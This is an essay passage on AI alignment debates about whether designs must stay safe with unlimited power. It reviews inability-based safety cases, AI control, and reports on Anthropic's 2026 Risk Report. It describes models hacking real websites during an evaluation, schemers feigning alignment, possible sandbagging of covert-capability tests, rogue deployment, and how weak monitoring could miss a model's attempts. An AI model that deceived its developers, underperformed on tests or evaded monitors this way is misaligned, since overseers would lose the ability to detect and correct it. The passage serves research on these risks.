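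Garrabrant answered that the two sides may have different jobs, and training may improve one skill faster than the other. If each update improves planning by 1 per cent and checking by 0.9 per cent, planning will have improved 2.7 times as much as checking after 1,000 updates, and about 140 times as much after 5,000. Christiano agreed that these were the interesting cases and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough.

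Asking what happens if one part of a system becomes omniscient is therefore a good way to find flaws. But requiring a system to be safe under any gap in ability between its parts before it is deployed would exclude almost every system that relies on a checker. Christiano's measured limit is a more reasonable rule for deployment, provided that someone keeps measuring the gap. The problem's research priority should depend on how unevenly skills grow in practice.

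### Exotic failures and likelier ones

A critic, probably Christiano, raised another objection, about priorities, in a comment under Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset. The critic thought existing approaches had some problems that were very likely to be fatal. For example, a method might work only if AI development took an unlikely course, or might make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. Other problems looked troubling mainly to someone thinking like a security expert. The critic worked on the first kind and thought MIRI was most interested in the second.

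Research time is limited, so researchers have to choose whether to work on preventing failure from X or failure from Y. To justify prioritizing Y, someone has to show that the project will fail unless researchers address Y, or that Y is much more likely or easier to fix than X.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the probabilities. Suppose a project succeeds only if it avoids both X, excessive cost, and Y, a failure that appears only when an AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

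| | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Success now | Success after halving X | Success after removing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gains unlikely | 80% | 10% | 18% | 54% | 20% |
| Sudden gains likely | 80% | 90% | 2% | 6% | 20% |

Halving the risk of excessive cost does far more good than removing the exotic failure in the first row, but less good in the second. The critic thought the arguments for working on Y relied mostly on "pretty implausible" claims about future AI progress, especially a very fast takeoff, and therefore planned to find workable approaches first and become more conservative later. On this view, early cryptographers would also have done well to start by finding the ideas they needed for practical secure communication.

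Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* contains the best reply. An investor describes a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods and plans to think about security once it has a prototype. Coral, a security expert, answers that nobody can add security at the end. Every part an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does every part that interacts with those parts. If AI is similar, researchers who solve X first may have to discard their solution when they turn to Y.

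Coral accepts that robust systems can do less and take longer to build. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, can't do a tenth of what the more general Ubuntu can. Coral expects a careful project in new territory to take at least two years or 50 per cent longer than a careless one, whichever is less, and calls even this very optimistic. Coral also accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that can't destroy anything important.

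The dialogue also measures progress in odds, which supports the critic in one respect. If a piece of work multiplies the odds of success by five, a project with odds of one to a million still has practically no chance, while a project with a 15 per cent chance rises to about 47 per cent. By the same reasoning, making a design omni-safe achieves little if the design is so expensive that nobody will use it.

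The objection is therefore strong against using the test alone to rank research. It has little force against using the test to find flaws, because imagining an omnipotent AI takes much less time than fixing what goes wrong. A voluntary rule for deployment would be weak, because following it is expensive and a less careful company can release a cheaper system. A rule that applied to everyone would reduce this problem but would be hard to enforce.

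### Designs that are safe but do too little

An AI that suspends itself as soon as anyone turns it on passes the omnipotence test. So passing doesn't show that a design is useful, and the precautions that help a design pass can make it less useful.

In an interview about his work at OpenAI, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a way to build a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. As with the drawing of the air conditioner, people who always refuse what they don't understand will lose useful plans, and Christiano pointed out that the loss would be permanent.

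One reply is to choose less ambitious tasks. Coral treats this as one of the sacrifices that security requires, and some valuable tasks can be done within narrow limits. For example, an AI that only writes mathematical proofs can be very useful even if it never acts on an idea that a computer can't check. This reply is less convincing for tasks such as running a company, where the AI constantly has to do things that nobody has approved in advance.

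A useless design's flaws still matter, but its uselessness should also count when ranking research. A group that cared only about passing would prefer an AI that does nothing to a useful one with a single fault that the group might be able to repair. If no useful design passes, that may be a reason to deploy nothing. Arbital describes someone asking a security professional for an operating system that nobody will hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake. The correct answer is "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

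### Would a person pass?

Some people doubt that a human could pass such a test. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope makes the related argument that some experiences, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion, would lead any person, however moral, to act badly. Pope doesn't conclude that all people are misaligned. Pope cares more about whether a person or an AI moves towards or away from situations that would undermine its values, and expects it to be far easier to build an AI that avoids such situations than one that is immune to all of them.

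Pope's argument is about harmful inputs, while the omnipotence test is about power. The LessWrong discussion *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?* comes closer to the test. It interprets the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely as a claim that people often behave well, and may sincerely believe in their own good intentions, only while they are weak, though it notes that the adage may not always be true. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai worries that even well-aligned AIs could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up.

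If trustworthy people would fail the omnipotence test, passing it can't be necessary for every kind of trust. But societies don't give anyone unlimited power, and they rely on courts, elections and other people to restrain those who have a lot of it. These restraints may not work on an AI that becomes much more capable than the people around it. The comparison with people is therefore a good argument for deploying some weak systems that would fail the test, but not for deploying systems that might escape human control.

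Also, some people might pass the test. A design passes if it stops and asks for help, and a cautious person who suddenly became omnipotent might do the same. An omnipotent agent of the kind Pope describes could easily avoid pain and exhaustion. But if power itself corrupts the agent, the test grants that power before the agent can refuse it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a less extreme standard in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He calls a system fully aligned if it doesn't misbehave in response to any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. A system fails if such an input leads it to seek more capability in a misaligned way, or if it misbehaves after such an input makes it more capable. This standard excludes physically impossible powers but covers physically possible gains in capability. A car-painting AI that would do harm only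 if it could travel faster than light would pass, but it would fail if some physically possible input could make it able to seize control of the world and it would then do so.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith focuses on a lower bar, under which developers need only give AIs goals that lead to good results with the options, constraints and abilities they will actually have. In principle, even a schemer, an AI that pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later, could meet this bar if people controlled its capabilities, options and incentives well enough. This is a plausible rule for deploying a particular system in a particular setting. But it requires designers to estimate the AI's limits, which Yudkowsky wanted them to avoid, and those estimates must stay correct for as long as the system runs.

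### Does machine learning resemble computer security?

The omnipotence test is based on an idea from computer security, that strange failures deserve attention. Arbital explains why with a story about a builder who puts a password-protected machine in a fortress. The builder has proved that the machine's program answers only "Yep" or "Nope" and performs a dangerous action only if it receives the password.

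The program compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, but an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one after another with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, repeated as needed to make the timing clear. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover timing.

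Pope doubts that security thinking transfers to machine learning. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time is close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat the method. Users may try to trick the finished AI, but that doesn't make the AI an adversary. Pope also thinks that machine learning is so unlike other fields that intuitions from any of them may mislead, and that security thinking would be a terrible way to teach children good values.

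One critic replied in the comments on Pope's post that parents do use security thinking when they childproof a house. The critic's more important point was that training searches for a program that scores well on some measure, and the program it finds may have goals that nobody intended. Unlike the training process, that program can think about how to get around its developers. The critic therefore considered "how does this break?" a basic question to ask about any alignment proposal.

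Pope agreed with the critic that security thinking is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists, but they disagreed about how many of the possible combinations of training data and scoring rules would produce one. The critic thought most would, so developers needed security thinking to choose a good combination. Yudkowsky responded briefly, asking for Pope's strongest point and objecting that Pope had replied to an unscripted podcast instead of Yudkowsky's more detailed written arguments.

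Pope's 99 per cent figure is less reassuring if developers can't tell which AIs are bad. If they train 50 AIs independently, the chance that at least one has bad values is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. But if they can recognise a bad AI before using it, they can discard it and try again.

A critic on Arbital had earlier found it "pretty defensible" to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so extremely well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive result of training may turn out to be a malicious superintelligence. Yudkowsky defended the second assumption with the example of evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. Pope rejects this comparison because evolution shaped the genes that set up human learning, whereas training directly shapes an AI's values and thinking.

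The omnipotence test relies only on the first assumption, so designers can still use it, despite Pope's objection, to find flaws in a goal they have written down. It is harder to apply to a trained system, because developers may not know what the system would do with unlimited power, or whether it has a stable goal. A strict deployment rule would then exclude every such system, including any that are safe. This might be a reason to study how to find out what a system has learned before trying to make it omni-safe.

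### Do small errors grow or shrink?

Christiano also questioned whether an AI's goals have to be exactly right. In his post *Corrigibility*, he argued that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences will still know that the overseer wants that idea to improve. The agent will therefore help people correct it and try to build successors closer to what they want.

Suppose an agent's picture of those preferences has an error of 10 per cent. If each successor halves the error, it falls to 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. If each successor increases it by half, it rises to 15 per cent and then 22.5 per cent. Christiano expected the error to shrink if the agent was corrigible enough to begin with. He compared its progress to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

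Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it became smarter and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano thought that people's objections to being misled would be fairly easy to predict, and that a smarter agent would predict them better. He conceded that an AI that has to learn corrigible reasoning can still fail in unfamiliar situations, and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against this.

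If Christiano is right, a design could fail the omnipotence test today and still lead to safe systems, because people and AIs would correct its errors along the way. This is a good reason not to abandon an approach merely because its first version fails. But correction takes time, and a sudden gain in power might leave none. The agent would then have to pause before acting, as Yudkowsky proposed.

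### Christiano's stories of failure

By 2021 Christiano had adopted a demanding standard of his own. He wanted training methods that would avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, whatever the facts about neural networks turned out to be. He would think of a method, then try to tell a plausible story about how it could fail. If he could, he changed the method or looked for another. His standard also ruled out methods that would make AI uncompetitive.

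One method Christiano considered would search for a model of the world that people could understand and use to make predictions. In the failure story, the AI described the world through the physics of its smallest parts, so people couldn't tell what was happening to the things they cared about. He then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But he found that the same problem remained if the AI used a simpler model that was still unfamiliar to people.

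This supports Yudkowsky's claim that an impossible case can expose a general flaw. The omnipotence test would already count that case as a failure, but Christiano needed a version that could happen, and was willing to add explicit assumptions about the world to rule out other stories. He still shared much of Yudkowsky's reasoning, and remarked that if code he had written was searching for ingenious ways to kill him, something had gone extremely wrong in a way that felt preventable.

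One reader objected that anyone can always say a method will fail in some situation nobody considered. Christiano replied that he keeps adding details to a failure story until it contradicts itself or he becomes fairly sure that it could happen, which he admitted requires judgement. The omnipotence test gives designers less room to dismiss an inconvenient story as implausible, but it provides no way to tell a likely failure from one that will never happen.

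Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method without a plausible failure story. He used the standard to choose what to work on, and did not consider passing it enough for deployment. Before using a method where failure would be catastrophic, he also wanted proofs of key properties where possible, tests with hostile inputs, and experiments under deliberately bad training conditions.

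His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, also has less demanding goals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates a neural network's average output from its internal numbers, using less computing than running the network on random samples. The algorithm is accurate on average across many networks, but its estimate for any particular network could be much worse.

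### How much depended on the speed of AI progress

Several of these disputes depended on how quickly AI would improve. Christiano's case for a measured gap between subsystems requires somebody to notice the gap as it grows. The plan to become more conservative later works only if there is time to do so. Pope expected capabilities to increase more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, though not necessarily more slowly.

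Christiano now thinks there may be very little time. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He thought the chance of this was roughly even if development continued as fast as possible. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress.

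A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

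These statements don't mean that Christiano has accepted the omnipotence test, which requires a design to be safe even with unlimited power. His main demand was that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival might steal its work and overtake it. He thought securing the algorithms would take months, possibly a year. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

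But his forecast weakens the argument for leaving exotic failures until later. That argument relied on doubts about very fast progress. Christiano now considers a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, a serious possibility within a year. If he is right, researchers may not have time to fix the problems they find if they wait until they have a workable approach before asking how it would fail in a much more capable system.

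## Do today's safety arguments depend on what an AI cannot do?

AI companies already use systems that nobody has shown to be safe at every level of power, so they need other reasons to believe these systems won't cause a disaster. The simplest reason is that a system isn't capable of doing serious harm. This is called an inability argument.

Joshua Clymer and co-authors described where such arguments fit in *Safety Cases*, a 2024 report. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They identified four kinds of argument that a developer could use in one:

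- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the measures around the system would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but would behave well.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Safety arguments based on inability or control fail the omnipotence test, because an omnipotent AI could do anything and get past any barrier. An argument based on trustworthiness passes only if the system would stay trustworthy with unlimited power. An argument based on deference requires the advisers to pass the same test. Clymer and co-authors expected developers to begin with inability arguments and rely more on the others as their systems improved.

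### What companies have claimed their models cannot do

In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed to have strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time while evading detection. It extended the argument to Opus 4.1, which had similar capabilities and risks, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Arguments of this kind eventually stop holding, so a developer has to check whether they still apply to each new model.

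Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether it had harmful aims. The report bases this claim partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and fooling a whole set of tests is a complex task.

Both arguments weaken as models get better at long tasks. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take a person weeks. This doesn't show that they could deceive their developers for weeks, because a single mistake may expose a deception, whereas mistakes in a program can be found by testing and fixed. But METR also found that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which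 an AI runs without its developer's permission.

Anthropic also used an inability argument in February 2026, when it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. If one researcher in 20 had found a way to make the model do such work, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 44 per cent of the time.

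### Why it matters whether a model can hide

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. One section lists eight ways that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe by tampering with the organisations using them. For example, a model might sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

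Anthropic considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it breaks the risk down into three factors:

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It rates most of these factors in words such as "low". Many of the ratings depend on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could undermine its developers' oversight, for instance by planning something harmful without any sign of it in its written reasoning. If models can't do this, a failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any.

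The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance of severe misalignment and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10 per cent of the harm. Multiplying these gives 0.5 per cent. If the models have strong covert capabilities, good test results are weaker evidence of alignment and monitoring catches less, so the two figures might be 20 and 80 per cent, which gives 16 per cent.

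Even if Anthropic is 90 per cent sure of its first claim, the combined figure is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 16, or about 2 per cent. More than three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Multiplying several small numbers is much less reassuring when they all depend on the same assumption.

Anthropic supports the claim with tests in which models were poor at reasoning opaquely and at disguising their actions. A model good at hiding might deliberately do badly on these tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. It concluded that its claims implied a very low risk, but rated the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty.

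Anthropic's argument about monitoring also assumes that models have limited skill. It expects that a model would need many attempts to cause most kinds of catastrophe, and that its staff would notice at least one. If monitoring has an independent 5 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 attempts. If a more skilful model needs only three attempts, the chance falls to 14 per cent.

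Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the Internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered this only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Arbital had told designers to plan for this kind of accidental access.

### METR's agreement and its reasons

METR's best guess, like Anthropic's overall verdict, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the July models' misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training.

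They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was relatively lightweight. It used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it gives a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence without any new tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

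If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, we can infer little from the low risk in July about the risk from a more capable model with the same training and safeguards. The low risk would depend on the model's weakness, as the car-painting agent's good record did, and that dependence is a bug under the omnipotence test.

### The case for relying on inability for a while

Developers have good reasons to tolerate the bug temporarily. They can test what a model can do today, but they can't give it unlimited power to see what it would do. A model with limited capabilities can still be useful, including for research on how to make later models safe. A developer who insisted that every model pass the omnipotence test might have nothing to deploy.

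But developers need to find out that an inability argument is about to fail while they can still act. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate research. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

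A model can cross an early warning threshold before it is dangerous, so METR's two conclusions are consistent. The delay is more worrying, because METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months and a developer sets the threshold at half the dangerous level, a 113-day review would use up almost the whole margin. Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, so developers should probably leave a wider margin.

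Someone must also be willing to act on the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a dispute about this between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, even if others continued. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

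Flexibility has some value because a threshold may measure the wrong thing. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its rivals to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to respond to an obvious danger even if no model has crossed a threshold. But Mowshowitz would rather they kept to their thresholds even when they thought a case shouldn't count, since companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. A temporary inability argument is particularly vulnerable to such exceptions, because the models that invalidate it are also the most useful ones.

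### What Google DeepMind plans for

A developer can also prepare for a chosen range of capabilities and expect to revise its plans later. Google DeepMind did this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which focuses on "exceptional AGI", meaning a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The company saw no fundamental obstacle to AI exceeding human ability, thought very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, and allowed that AI might speed up its own development. But it assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities would not jump far beyond what people would expect from the added computing power and research effort.

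Progress can be continuous in this sense and still very fast. If automated researchers do ten times as much research, a year's progress might take about five weeks. Google DeepMind's assumption would still hold, but people would have only five weeks to test their safeguards and fix any faults.

This plan allows for dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't depend on the AI's inability in the way Anthropic's July assessment did. It depends on the assumption that developers can learn from each system before they build a much more capable one. The omnipotence test doesn't allow that assumption, but Google DeepMind states it openly, so the plan meets Garrabrant's more lenient standard.

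### Motives, options and the chance of success

Inability arguments concern what an AI can do rather than what it would choose, which is the subject of the omnipotence test. Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that discussions of alignment focus too heavily on two extremes: trusting an AI with almost any amount of power, and staying safe even if its motives are as bad as possible. Carlsmith thinks much of what keeps people from harming one another lies between these extremes, as when societies both make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

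His framework starts with the conditions under which an AI would "go rogue" by seeking power in ways that nobody intended. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stealing more computing power but not have time to do so.

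Even then, going rogue has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she'll have to leave the country and live under a false identity. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to fail.

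We can put made-up numbers on these. Suppose her present life is worth 20 to her, the money is worth 100, her dislike of stealing takes 30 off that, and failure is worth −60. If p is her chance of success, theft is worth

p × (100 − 30) − (1 − p) × 60

| Situation | Value of theft | Value of not stealing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of success | 5 | 20 | Keep her job |
| 90 per cent chance of success | 57 | 20 | Steal |
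| 90 per cent chance, but a much better job | 57 | 60 | Keep her job |
| 90 per cent chance, but she dislikes stealing three times as much | 3 | 20 | Keep her job |
| Certain success by a method she doesn't mind | 100 | 20 | Steal |

Her employer can influence this choice by improving security, which lowers her chance of success, and by raising her pay, which makes her job more valuable to her. Carlsmith calls the corresponding approaches for AI "option control", which shapes what an AI can do, and "motivation control", which shapes what it wants. A developer could combine them without perfecting either.

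The last row covers the omnipotence test. An omnipotent agent can't fail, so fear of failure no longer restrains it. It can also choose among so many methods that it will probably find one it has no objection to. Its choice then depends only on whether it prefers the result to its best alternative. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an AI that could take over the world very easily in many ways, and suggests that the classic argument for expecting AIs to seek power grew out of this extreme case.

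This supports a less demanding standard for systems well short of such power. Carlsmith thinks a mixture of option control and motivation control is especially plausible for AIs that are not yet superintelligent but could help with alignment research. A developer can also use his framework to examine an inability argument more precisely, by asking how low a system's chance of success has to be, given what is known about its motives, and how quickly that chance is rising.

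But developers would need to know those motives fairly well. The employee changes her mind when her chance of success passes about 62 per cent, but nobody could calculate that threshold without knowing the other numbers. Carlsmith also considers it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could take over easily, particularly if progress is fast. He thinks people should try to avoid this and may well be able to. He expects it to be much harder to avoid a world, even one without a single dominant AI, in which people keep control only because AIs choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict them succeed.

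### An AI that understands without wanting

Some researchers are still looking for designs that would stay safe at any level of intelligence. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed one. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would understand the world without wanting to change it. Its main part, the estimator, would give probabilities in answer to questions such as whether a drug will work or an action will cause harm.

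"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that a system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, available actions and preferences about what happens. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have few available actions and almost no preferences. If it were safe only because it had few actions available, this would be another argument that depends on what an AI cannot do. A lack of preferences could pass the omnipotence test, because a system that doesn't prefer any outcome has no reason to use unlimited power to bring one about.

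Text written by people reflects their goals and mistakes, so Fornasiere and colleagues would label each claim in the training data with its source. The system would learn that a particular person said the Earth is flat, and would have to work out for itself whether that was true.

They would also train the estimator without feedback about the effects of its answers, which they call "consequence invariance". This is harder than it sounds, because a prediction can influence the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing if the estimator publishes a figure of 40 per cent, but a 99 per cent chance if it publishes 99 per cent, because customers panic. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared error is 0.24 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so an estimator trained to reduce its error measured after publication would learn to cause the panic.

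Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask how likely the collapse would be after each of several answers the estimator could give. A separate rule would then choose among the accurate answers without considering their effects. For example, it could choose the answer that commits least about the future, which here is 40 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that ensuring the estimator evaluates these hypothetical cases correctly is an open problem. The bank can respond to only one published forecast, so nobody can observe what would have happened after the others.

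The design assumes that understanding can be separated from preference. Prediction doesn't logically require preference, since the laws of physics apply in the same way whoever gets hurt. It is less clear that a trained neural network will predict without having preferences. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network with random settings is very unlikely to start with a coherent goal, and that their training would not push it towards one. They also want the system to set out its causal reasoning in a form people can inspect, which should make any hidden goals easier to find.

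A second part of the system, the generator, would propose hypotheses and arguments. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require it to be neutral, because the estimator would judge whatever it produced. This arrangement is safe only if the generator can't find arguments that fool the estimator. Weaker programs have beaten the Go program KataGo, which is a reason for caution.

People could also turn an estimator into an agent by asking which action was most likely to achieve their goal, carrying it out, and then asking again. The goal would be the user's, but the resulting plan could be just as dangerous, so passing the omnipotence test would not make the Scientist AI safe no matter who used it. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, block questions about what agents would do, and have another copy of the system estimate whether an answer would probably cause harm. LawZero is still building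 and testing the Scientist AI's components.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepts that an AI will have a goal and proposes that the goal should be corrigibility itself. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, a 2024 series of essays, Harms argued against adding corrigibility to an AI that also has other goals, because the goals can conflict, as they did for the coffee robot. A robot that cared only about keeping its owner able to correct it would fetch coffee because its owner had asked, and would have no separate interest in finishing the task.

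Like Christiano, Harms also hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its developers correct its remaining faults.

The proposal assumes that corrigibility is simple enough for an AI to learn, and that developers can train an AI to want nothing else. It also lets the people in charge choose the AI's tasks, so a perfectly corrigible AI could do great harm on their orders. Harms has since acknowledged that his mathematical definition of corrigibility doesn't work and that he overstated how readily a nearly corrigible AI would correct itself. He still prefers corrigibility to a full set of human values as a target.

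A faulty definition of corrigibility would matter most if the AI had unlimited power. Suppose the definition measured corrigibility by how many opportunities people had to correct the AI. An omnipotent AI might then keep people at its controls for the rest of their lives and give them endless faults to fix.
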